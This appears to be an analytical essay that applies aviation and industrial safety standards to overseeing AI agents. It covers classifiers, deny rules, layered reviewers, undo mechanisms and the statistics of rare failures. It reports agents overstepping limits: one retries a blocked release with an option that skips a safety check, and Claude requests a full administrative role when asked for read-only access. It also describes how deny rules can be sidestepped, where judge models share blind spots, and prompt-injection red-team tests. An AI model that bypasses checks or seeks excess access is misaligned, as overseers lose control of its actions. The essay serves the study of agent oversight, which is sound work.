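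The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, so they limited all the systems together to one per 10 million hours. Later they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, so the one-in-a-billion figure applies to each failure condition, not the whole aircraft. Rabanser and colleagues, who take aviation as a model for agents, describe it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, without making this distinction clear. The FAA says its numbers are not goals for accident rates.

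The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so meeting the probability target is not enough. The manufacturer must assume that any one part will fail on any flight and design the aircraft to survive it. A valve with a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing would still be unacceptable if its failure alone could bring down the aircraft. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but manufacturers may not use probability calculations to argue for an exception.

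A "single failure" also includes any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent. If two pumps share a power supply, their failures could therefore count as a single failure, since losing power would stop both.

### Integrity levels for safety equipment

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the equipment that shuts down a chemical plant when pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. According to The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), level 1 equipment has a failure rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the range for level 4 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

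Other sources define level 4 differently. Rabanser and colleagues put it below 1 in 100,000, and HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives a lower limit of 1 in a million in guidance it wrote while parts of the standard were still in draft. The Association's figures are the ones to use because its guide is based on the standard's 2010 edition.

For equipment that works continuously, IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour. HSE gives one in a billion as the lowest rate that anyone may claim. The FAA uses the same number in aviation, but requires manufacturers to achieve it.

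The required level depends on how much the equipment has to reduce the risk, so likelihood matters as well as consequence. One method in IEC's guidance uses a matrix of how severe the hazardous event would be. The standard also restricts the equipment's design. Under one of its routes, level 3 equipment must keep working after any one hardware fault and level 4 equipment after any two, according to a chart by the equipment maker PR electronics.

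Backup parts help much less if they can fail together. The Association's guide works through a pressure protection system in which either of two valves can stop the flow, and assumes that 10% of valve failures have a cause that disables both. Both valves would then fail on about 1 in 950 occasions, compared with about 1 in 8,000 if they failed independently.

People are unreliable safeguards by these standards. HSE assumes that an operator responding to an alarm will typically fail 1 time in 10, or at best 1 time in 100 with exceptional training and design. A human check alone could therefore never reach level 3 or 4. HSE also tells plant operators to look for ways to remove the hazard and to prefer simple measures to complex ones.

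### Sorting an agent's actions

Guidance for AI agents has begun to use similar classes. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI with co-authors at OpenAI and Microsoft, sorts agents by the stakes of their actions, whether anyone can reverse those actions, and how freely the agent can choose tools and remember past sessions. Writing a biography is low-stakes, while altering critical code is high-stakes. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment is reversible. Partnership on AI uses these factors to decide how closely to monitor an agent, not to ban anything.

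AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, goes further and attaches a rule to each class.

- Autonomous: the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself.
- Notify: the agent carries out medium-risk actions and tells an operator.
- Approve: a person has to approve any action that is high-risk or irreversible.

A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so the agent can't skip a rule by forgetting it. If no reviewer responds in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. Unlike the FAA's scheme, this one doesn't set a failure rate for each class, so it can be used without good data, but nobody has to show that the approvals work.

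Neither scheme has a single-failure rule, though one is easy to write. Under such a rule, the company would assume that the agent will eventually take any action its credentials allow, and would reject any setup in which one such action could be catastrophic, even if the agent had a high benchmark score.

The FAA's broad definition of a single failure matters even more for agents than for aircraft, because an agent's errors are often linked. If an agent can delete both a database and its backups, a single misunderstanding could lead it to delete both, even though that takes two commands.

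A reviewer may share the agent's misunderstanding. Claude Code's classifier is usually a Claude model, like the agent it checks. Anthropic says that in the standard setup, the classifier doesn't see the results of tool calls, so hostile text on a web page can't manipulate it directly. But both models still read the user's instructions, and a badly worded request could mislead both.

### Reducing the loss instead of the error rate

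Review and redesign change different parts of the expected loss, p × L. Review lowers the chance that an error goes through, but an error that does still costs L. A backup doesn't prevent errors. It makes most of them cheaper. If restoring the data costs r and the backup fails with probability q, the expected loss is

p × [(1 − q) × r + q × L]

Take the agent that wrongly deletes a $50,000 file once in 100 tasks. Suppose a reviewer would catch 80% of its errors, or a backup would restore 99% of the deleted files at $20 each. The figures below exclude the cost of reviews and backups.

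| Safeguard | Mean loss per task | CVaR, worst 1% of tasks | Files lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $50,000 | 1 in 100 tasks |
| Review | $100 | $10,000 | 1 in 500 tasks |
| Backup | $5.20 | $520 | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Both | $1.04 | $104 | 1 in 50,000 tasks |

Much of the difference comes from the assumed success rates, since a reviewer who caught 99% of errors would also bring the mean down to $5. But reviewers have to recognize an error before it happens, while a backup works even if nobody saw anything wrong with the command. The company can also test its backups by restoring files. It can test reviewers by planting dangerous commands, but those may not look much like the agent's real mistakes.

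The backup has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. If one in ten of the errors that delete a file also deletes its backup, the mean loss rises from $5.20 to about $55 per task. A separate account that can add copies but not delete them would prevent this, as long as the agent can't change the account's permissions.

Even a good backup sometimes fails, and then the loss is still $50,000. Narrow permissions lower the maximum loss. In a case Anthropic reports from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control. A classifier blocked the request. If Claude's own credentials hadn't allowed it to grant that role, the outcome wouldn't have depended on the classifier.

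Delay gives people time to undo an action. A company can hold payments for an hour, keep deleted files for 30 days, or release a change in stages. Suppose an agent sets a wrong price that costs the company $5 for each of its 10,000 customers. If the price goes to 100 customers first and someone notices before the rest get it, the loss is $500 instead of $50,000. If someone notices in time nine times out of ten, the average loss from a wrong price is $5,450. Staging does little about faults that appear only after the delay ends, such as an error in a tax calculation that nobody checks until the end of the year.

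These methods can also satisfy people who weight errors by cost. For the improved deleter, which makes one error in 500,000 tasks, review costs far more than it saves. But if a backup costs one cent per deletion, backing up 500,000 deletions would cost $5,000 and prevent about $49,500 of losses on average.

### Actions the classifier should never approve

Restoring a backup does not make a password secret again once it has reached a public website. This may be why sending private data outside the company's systems is the only action on Claude Code's built-in list of "hard denies", which are actions its classifier should never approve. Organizations can add their own entries. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the fixed order in which the classifier applies its rules.

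1. Hard denies block an action whatever the user says.
2. Soft denies block destructive actions, such as putting new code into production, unless one of the next two steps clears them.
3. Exceptions written by the user or the organization clear the soft denies that they match.
4. A user's direct request for that exact action clears the remaining soft denies.

For example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, which can overwrite other people's work, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

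A hard deny can fail because it depends on the classifier recognizing the action. For a stricter guarantee, organizations can write deny rules, which the software applies before the classifier runs. Anthropic says these rules hold in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Because the software enforces them, neither the model nor instructions in a prompt can override them. *Auto Mode*, a documentation page for the rival coding agent Qwen Code, describes the same arrangement.

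Instructions given in conversation are much weaker than fixed rules. If a user tells Claude Code not to push any code, its classifier will block pushes, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time. In a long session, the software may shorten the conversation and drop the message containing the instruction.

Many deny rules are weak because they match the wording of a command. A rule for commands that start with "git push" will miss the same command with a folder option inserted before "push". An overseer must therefore choose between a classifier that can judge what a command would do but is sometimes wrong, and a text rule that always blocks the wording it matches but is easy to sidestep by accident.

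### Incomplete lists and changing targets

Any list of forbidden actions will omit some dangerous ones. Claude Code's default list of blocked actions has more than 40 entries, and it keeps growing. Version 2.1.257 added a block on requests for the host machine's cloud credentials. Version 2.1.261 added a block on links to public sharing sites in which the web address itself contains the shared material, a kind of leak that few people would anticipate.

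The usual approach is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. Claude Code has a mode that does this, though it also allows harmless actions such as reading the project's files. This approach blocks most dangers that nobody anticipated, but it also stops the agent whenever it needs a harmless tool that nobody thought to list. The list can still permit dangerous actions if a rule allows any command that begins a certain way, because the agent can add a destructive option at the end.

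A harder problem is that the same command can be routine or disastrous. Pushing code to the team's private repository is normal work, but pushing it to a public one may be a leak. The same delete command can remove a scratch folder or a customer database. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks where a push is going. If a forced delete gives its target as a variable whose value the classifier can't find, the classifier blocks it until the agent writes out the actual path. Other checks are rougher. By default, the classifier treats any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive, so it could miss a production server called "db-7" unless someone had added it to the list.

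Companies can avoid much of this by applying the rule to the target instead of the command. A database that blocks deletions from the agent's account will block them however the agent phrases the command. Most companies could probably list their critical databases more completely than the commands that might damage them. But the rule doesn't distinguish correct deletions from wrong ones, so if deleting records is part of the agent's job, someone still has to judge each case.

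### When permitted steps add up

A rule might require an agent to get a person's approval for any payment over $10,000, but the agent could still make 30 payments of $9,900, a total of $297,000, without approval. The FAA warns of the same problem in aircraft, where several minor failures can together be catastrophic, and requires manufacturers to consider combinations of failures as well as single ones.

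Some dangerous actions by coding agents are harder to spot. An agent could change the address a repository pushes to, so that a later, ordinary push sends the code to a stranger. It could also add a step to an automated build so that the next run sends out a password. Claude Code blocks the change of address unless the user has named the new address. It blocks the build step when the agent tries to save it to the repository, before the step has done any harm.

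Rules like these cover only the combinations someone has thought of, but a limit on the total covers more. A cap of $20,000 a day would stop the series of payments after the second, and the shared budget in TAS applies the same idea to risk. Companies can also separate abilities, so that an agent that reads confidential files cannot send anything outside. This works within one company, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that when agents from different organizations deal with each other, failures can emerge that no single organization's controls can address.

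### When strict rules make people leave

People may switch off a safeguard they find too strict, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start in the mode that skips permission prompts. Hard denies could lead more people to switch safeguards off, because Anthropic says a user who wants to run a forbidden action has to leave auto mode or type the command by hand. Someone who leaves auto mode for one upload and doesn't return to it loses the classifier's protection against everything else.

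One reply to the concern that people will bypass fixed rules is to forbid very little. Claude Code has a single built-in hard deny and dozens of soft denies that a clear request can lift. Better automatic checks may also give people less reason to bypass them. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

A company can also prevent its users from overriding the most important rules. Deny rules set by an administrator still apply when a user turns off the prompts, whereas a developer's own exception can override an organization's soft denies. But a rule nobody can lift will sometimes block something useful, perhaps during an emergency when an engineer needs to delete a corrupted table at once. A procedure for a second person to lift the rule would help, but it would bring back the human check that the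 rule was meant to replace.

### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Aircraft manufacturers know what parts they use, and decades of service records show how those parts tend to fail. The FAA still considers the failure rates too imprecise for exact calculations, and accepts a result up to three times the limit for the two most serious classes. Failure rates for agents are much harder to estimate. Reid and colleagues write that researchers often don't agree on how to describe a single agent's failures or measure their frequency. A limit of one in a billion for an agent would therefore mean little, because nobody could show that the agent met it.

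Agents look for ways around obstacles. In one of Anthropic's examples, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A classifier blocked the second attempt. A rule for agents has to cover the alternatives an agent might try after the first refusal, as well as the original action.

Aviation has faced a milder form of this uncertainty. In 1998, a working group advising the FAA worried that methods suited to simple equipment might not cover complex systems built on software. Regulators and manufacturers responded by adding strict controls on how engineers design, check and test such systems. According to HSE, IEC 61508 is also more demanding for parts whose behavior engineers can't define well.

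When aviation regulators can't estimate a probability, they rely on fixed requirements. Evacuations can happen in so many ways that the FAA can't define suitable scenarios for testing escape equipment against its probability limits, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests. For brakes, it requires that no single failure more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop, and it regards this as safe enough without an analysis of when or how often the failure might happen.

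These cases support fixed rules for agents. A limit on what each failure can do remains useful even when nobody can estimate how often an agent will fail, whereas numerical limits on failure rates lose much of their value. The brake rule works because brakes have one job and engineers can measure the result in meters. A similar rule suits a customer-service agent that can only issue refunds of up to $100. No such measure exists for an agent that can run any command and browse the web. The nearest equivalent is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach.

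A sandbox doesn't help when the task itself requires dangerous actions. A deployment agent, for example, has to be allowed to change live systems. The company can release changes in stages and keep the old version ready, but some changes will remain risky. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for such high-stakes changes.

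## Where each rule sends the same reviewers

To make the four positions easier to compare, the invented example below applies them to the same agent and the same reviewers. The agent takes 100,000 actions a month, which fall into three classes.

| Class | Actions | Share wrong | Errors | Loss per error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95,000 | 2% | 1,900 | $1 | $1,900 |
| Recoverable | 4,200 | 1% | 42 | $100 | $4,200 |
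| Irreversible | 800 | 0.5% | 4 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

A routine action might format a file, a recoverable one might overwrite a spreadsheet that has a backup, and an irreversible one might delete records that have no backup. The 0.8% share of irreversible actions matches Anthropic's estimate for real tool calls. In this example, reviewers can check 5,000 actions a month. They catch 80% of the errors in the actions they check, never block a correct action, and don't get tired as real reviewers do.

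### Fewest errors or smallest loss

Checking 1,000 actions catches, on average, 16 errors if the actions are routine, eight if they are recoverable and four if they are irreversible. A company that wants the fewest errors therefore uses all 5,000 reviews on routine actions, which catches 80 errors and saves $80.

Ranking actions by loss prevented reverses the order. A review prevents an average loss of $40 on an irreversible action, 80 cents on a recoverable one and 1.6 cents on a routine one. The company would check all 800 irreversible and all 4,200 recoverable actions, which would use up the budget exactly.

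| Actions checked | Errors left | Error rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,946 | 1.95% | $46,100 |
| Routine only | 1,866 | 1.87% | $46,020 |
| Recoverable and irreversible | 1,909 | 1.91% | $10,740 |

The plan with the higher pass rate has more than four times the expected loss. A company that measured only pass rates would have trouble telling the two plans apart, because detecting a difference of 0.04 percentage points would take hundreds of thousands of judged actions. If the company's target were a 98% pass rate, the agent would meet it without review, so the cheapest policy would be to check nothing.

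The ranking by loss also depends on how well reviewers can deal with each kind of error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank AI answers for review by the chance of an error, times how fixable it is, times its impact, divided by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by the chance of an error alone sent reviewers almost as many wrong answers as their value ranking did, but the available evidence could correct only about 43 of them, compared with 102 under the value ranking.

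The value ranking also left more severity-weighted error unreviewed, because some of the most serious mistakes were hard to fix. This is less of a problem at a review gate, where a reviewer can block a bad deletion without knowing what the agent should have done instead. In the invented example, recoverable actions would be a better use of reviewers' time only if reviewers caught fewer than 1.6% of irreversible errors.

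### Adding a 1% limit

Now suppose the company wants at most a 1% chance a month of any irreversible error. If errors occur independently and an average of m get through each month, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m) under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. Checking only routine actions lets all four irreversible errors through, so the chance is 98%. Checking the two costlier classes lets through an average of 0.8, and the chance is still 55%.

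With an expected loss of $10,740 instead of $46,100, the company would still suffer an irreversible loss in more than half of all months. The expected loss alone does not show this.

To meet the limit, the company can let through only about one irreversible error every 100 months, so it would have to catch 99.75% of them. A single check that catches 80% is not enough. Further checks help if each one catches 80% of what the earlier ones missed.

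| Checks on each irreversible action | Errors left a month | Chance of at least one | Average loss prevented by the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 55% | $40 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 15% | $8 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 3% | $1.60 |
| 4 | 0.0064 | 0.6% | $0.32 |

Supporters of cost weighting can partly answer this. If the company may check an action more than once, reviewers who rank checks by loss prevented would already give each irreversible action a second and third check, because each saves more than the 80 cents saved by checking a recoverable action. They wouldn't add a fourth. With three checks on every irreversible action and the remaining 2,600 reviews spent on recoverable ones, the expected loss is $4,340 and the chance of an irreversible error is 3%. With four checks, the expected loss rises to $4,724 and the chance falls to 0.6%. The two sides disagree over whether that reduction is worth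 $384 a month.

The Poisson figures would change if errors came in groups. If one misread instruction caused four wrong deletions at once, and this happened about once a month, the chance of a bad month without review would be 63% instead of 98%, but each event would cost $40,000.

### When checks share a blind spot

Four checks reach 0.6% only if they miss errors independently. Arguments for layered protection often start from this assumption. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), for example, multiplies two 10% failure rates to get 1% before considering whether AI safety measures might fail together. Engineers call it common cause failure when safeguards fail together for a shared reason, and it weakened the pair of valves in The 61508 Association's example.

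A simple model shows how large the effect can be. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, splits the failure of two barriers into a part with a shared cause and a part in which each fails separately. Extended to k checks, the share of errors that all of them miss is

s + (1 − s) × q^k

where s is the share that no check can catch and q is the share of the remaining errors that each check misses. Adding checks shrinks only the second term. In the example, a blind spot covering more than 0.25% of irreversible errors, or one in 400, would break the 1% limit by itself. If it covered 5% of them, the chance of an irreversible error would stay at about 18% a month however many checks the company added.

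Checks on agents miss the same actions more often than chance would predict. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked, counting an escalation to a person as a catch. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2% of the actions, whereas independent judges would both have missed 1.1%. A third judge from the same company caught only three of the 29 actions that both had missed.

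In the invented example, if every further check only halved the remaining errors, as the second judge roughly did, the company would need eight checks on each irreversible action. That comes to 6,400 reviews, more than its budget.

Yang got much better results by adding a different kind of check to the three judges. This was a set of 174 text-matching rules, which caught 22 of the 26 remaining actions. This may be because the rules match patterns in a command while the judges interpret it, so they make different errors. But the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems and databases, which they hadn't been written for. Yang could not establish that the rules and judges were fully independent, and no attacker in the study adapted to either.

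Using judges from several companies does not reliably make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. On the same 51 questions, all nine were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and find stronger dependence among the most accurate judges. Both studies measured judgments about text, so the exact figures may not apply to judgments about agents' actions.

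In a 1986 experiment described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers each wrote their own version of the same program without communicating. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. It also cites a repeat of the experiment with coding agents, which found substantial shared failure.

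### What a fixed rule would change

A rule that sends every irreversible action to a person assigns the first 800 reviews to the same actions as the ranking by loss. It therefore leaves the same 55% chance of an irreversible error, but writing the rule doesn't require estimating an error rate.

Blocking all 800 actions would bring the chance to zero if the rule recognized every one. It would also free reviewers for other work and cut the expected loss to about $2,730. But it would stop 796 correct actions along with the four wrong ones. Blocking is cheaper overall than checking each action four times only if stopping a correct action costs the company less than about $2.50. If employees did the same work by hand, the company would also have to count their mistakes.

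Where the company draws the boundary of a class matters too. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see which actions various rules would have held for approval.

| Actions held for approval | Attacks in which the rule held the harmful action | Approvals requested in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Actions that write or change something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
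| As above, plus possible leaks after the agent has read data | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The third rule covered 11 more attacks than the second, with nine more approval requests. Covering those 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data, which a list based on obvious severity would probably leave out. The replay doesn't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

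### What a working undo would change

An undo lowers the number of errors that become permanent without stopping any correct actions. To meet the 1% limit, it would have to work about 98.7% of the time after one check on each irreversible action, 93.7% after two checks, and 69% after three.

Suppose an undo works 99% of the time and each restoration costs $100. With one check on every recoverable and irreversible action, the expected loss falls to about $2,900 before counting the cost of the backups, much lower than with four checks. The chance of a permanent loss falls to 0.8%, slightly higher than the 0.6% with four checks. Both plans meet the 1% limit.

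Public reports give little reason to assume a 99% recovery rate. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 reports of people using recovery features in real agent work. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully recovered the work in one of the 15 reports that involved it. In another report, a user ran an undo command to remove a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work. These counts overstate how often recovery fails, because people mostly file reports when something breaks, but they still show that a company should test its undo before relying on it.

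Such a test should check more than whether the old files come back. When Waghmare and Sufi reversed a code commit made during an unfinished merge, the files returned but the record of the merge did not. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. They had a language model analyze 95 failed runs and concluded that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

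An undo is more useful when the system also holds back actions that have effects outside it. The system in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's changes in a temporary copy and queues messages and other outgoing actions, releasing them only after checking the task as a whole. In 45 test workflows designed to end in a violation, Cordon stopped all 45 before any harmful effect took hold, while versions of existing defenses stopped 14. But Cordon can't treat a message as recoverable once it has left the queue.

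### When the rules agree

Minimizing errors and minimizing loss lead to the same reviews if every error causes the same loss and reviewers are equally good and quick at catching each kind. Park and colleagues make the same point about their formula, which reduces to the chance of an error when everything else is constant. The two targets also lead to the same reviews if the most harmful actions happen to be the most error-prone. If 3% of irreversible actions and 2.5% of recoverable ones were wrong, even a company that cared only about its pass rate would check those classes first.

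A larger budget also narrows the gap. With 100,000 reviews, the company would check every action once under either target. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, found a similar pattern when choosing which scenarios to test before deployment. With only 50 trials, a method that took impact into account found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that testing with perfect knowledge would have found, compared with 25% for equal testing. Its advantage shrank as the number of trials approached the number of scenarios.

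A tail limit changes nothing if the plan with the smallest expected loss already meets it. In the example, one check on each action would be enough to meet the limit if the agent got only one in 16,000 irreversible actions wrong instead of one in 200.

Fixed rules are compatible with all the other positions when they forbid something the agent has no need to do. An agent that writes weekly reports doesn't need permission to delete customer records, so removing that permission doesn't lower its pass rate or reduce the useful work it does.

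### Using the rules together

Most agents won't meet all of those conditions, but the company can still apply the rules in sequence.

The company first applies fixed rules, removing the permissions the agent doesn't need and making other actions reversible where it can. Suppose 600 of the 800 irreversible actions are deletions that could move files to a 30-day trash folder instead. A wrong deletion then costs $100 rather than $10,000 if someone notices it within 30 days. The other 200 actions remain irreversible and average one error a month in total.

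Later judgments must not override these rules. Claude Code and the agent software described in *Agentao* (2026) can both apply their strictest denials first. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) applies its prohibitions last, so that they remove a high-risk permission regardless of what the earlier layers decided.

**Reviews then go where they prevent the most loss.** In the example, each of the 200 irreversible actions is checked three times, which takes 600 reviews. Another 500 go to a random sample, and the remaining 3,900 go to recoverable actions. The expected loss is about $3,350 a month.

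The company next tests this plan against the tail limit. If the checks are independent, the chance of an irreversible error is 0.8%, so the plan passes without a fourth check. If all the checks miss the same 5% of errors, the chance is about 5% and the plan fails. The company would then do better to add a different kind of protection, such as a tested way to undo the agent's actions, than another similar reviewer. It could also let the agent take fewer irreversible actions. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when reviewers have more work than they can handle.

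**A rise in the average error rate can signal drift.** *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends full reviews of randomly chosen cases, because reviewers can otherwise miss mistakes in whatever they weren't asked to check. In a normal month, reviewers would find about eight errors in the sample of 500. If they found 16, the agent or its work would probably have changed, and the company should re-estimate the error rates.

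On average, though, a sample of 500 would contain only one irreversible action, so it would provide very little information about how often those actions go wrong. If their error rate tripled, the chance of an irreversible error would rise to 2.4%, well above the limit, while the overall error rate would rise only from 1.946% to 1.948%.

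## Whether rare failures can be measured in advance

A company that sets a 1% monthly limit on irreversible errors has to show that its agent meets the limit. Supporters of averages argue that nobody can do this in advance. A few hundred judged tasks are enough to check a pass rate, but an agent could run for years without an irreversible error and still be over the limit. Supporters of tail limits reply that a pass rate is easy to measure because it mostly counts small, common errors, so knowing it to within a percentage point doesn't help a company judge whether it will lose its database.

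### The rule of three

Suppose each action has the same probability, p, of a severe failure, and failures are independent. The chance that n actions in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, an agent that has completed 300 actions without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million actions without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

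The agent also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million actions without a failure. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

By the same arithmetic, the company would need about 300 months, or 25 years, without an irreversible error to show that the monthly chance of one is below 1%.

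Cost weighting has this problem too, even though it uses an average. The improved deleter's true mean loss is 10 cents a task, but after n clean deletions the upper bound on the mean is 3 × $50,000/n, so it takes 150,000 clean deletions to show that the mean is below $1. For the formatter, whose errors cost $10, a few hundred tasks would be enough. The argument from measurement is therefore a reason to prefer the plain pass rate to cost weighting as well as to tail limits.

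### Why testing falls short for critical software

Engineers had a similar dispute about aircraft software in the early 1990s. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just met it would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

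They also asked whether a program's debugging history could shorten the testing time. Reliability growth models use the record of a program's failures and repairs to predict how reliable it will be after the next repair. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

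Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees the software run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it survives another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Anyone who is confident after such a short test that it will run for a million hours without failing must have been nearly as confident before the test. That confidence could come from the design or the developer's record, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence usually supports only modest claims.

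According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its strictest integrity level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Agents are easier to test than flight controls in one respect. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, producing a failure at the same standard would take only 1.3 years of testing on average. Agents act less often than a flight computer, which acts ten times a second for hours, and a company can run thousands of simulated copies of an agent at once, so three million test actions are feasible.

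Judging three million actions is harder than generating them. At two minutes each, reviewers would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. An automated judge would be cheaper, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, someone would have to search through about 3,000 false alarms to find the one real failure. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same shift in ordinary software, where cheap computing had made very long tests feasible and the main doubts were now whether the simulated environment and the judging of results could be trusted.

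The 2011 article also describes two opposite responses to the problem. Some engineers wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether. Others defended certifying systems without a demonstration of reliability because none was possible. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both views, because whoever decides on deployment can use a calculation that shows how little ground there is for confidence. This is a good answer to the claim that an unverifiable limit is worthless. For example, a company that needs 300 months without a severe failure and has six knows that its case rests on something other than the agent's record, such as backups or narrow permissions.

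### What published safety figures establish

Anthropic's launch tests of its classifier measured some kinds of error more precisely than others. The intervals below use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Measurement | Cases | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangerous actions missed | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
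| Ordinary actions blocked | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The real dangerous actions came from staff sessions, and Anthropic explains that the set is small because Claude has to attempt such an action before anyone can record it. The company could generate as many synthetic leaks as it liked, which made the estimate more precise but less relevant to what agents do by accident. Needless interruptions are the best-measured error and also the least harmful.

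An interval from 9% to 30% is still narrow compared with other uncertainties, such as how often an agent attempts a dangerous action. If it attempts one once in 10,000 tool calls, the classifier would let one through every 33,000 to 111,000 calls. If it attempts one only once in a million calls, those numbers rise a hundredfold. A company setting a limit on severe harm would therefore gain more from measuring how often its agent attempts dangerous actions than from doubling the 52 test cases.

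In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with a classifier running. Trajectory Labs, the outside tester, hid hostile instructions in material the agents read. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 0.42% on the success rate.

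Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so the 720 runs may not be independent. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, the nine repeats would add no information, the effective sample size would be 72, and the upper bound would be 4.1%. When runs are partly correlated, survey statisticians use an effective sample size of 720/(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

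| Correlation between repeats | Effective attempts | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from a test with no successful attacks. The same scenarios produced 42 successes against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer, and a breakdown by scenario would show whether they came from a few scenarios or many. If a company's agents face 100 such attacks a month, the lowest bound allows about one success every two or three months, and the highest allows four a month.

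The test also gives little evidence that the classifier helped. With no permission checks, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720 attacks. If the classifier made no difference, another 2,160 independent attempts would still produce no successes about 14% of the time. Most of the resistance in this test seems to have come from the models themselves.

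These bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 in the sample. Those attacks were optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and an attacker who optimized them against a current model might succeed more often.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

The rule of three uses only one yes-or-no result from each trial. A company might need far fewer trials if it also measured how close each one came to failure.

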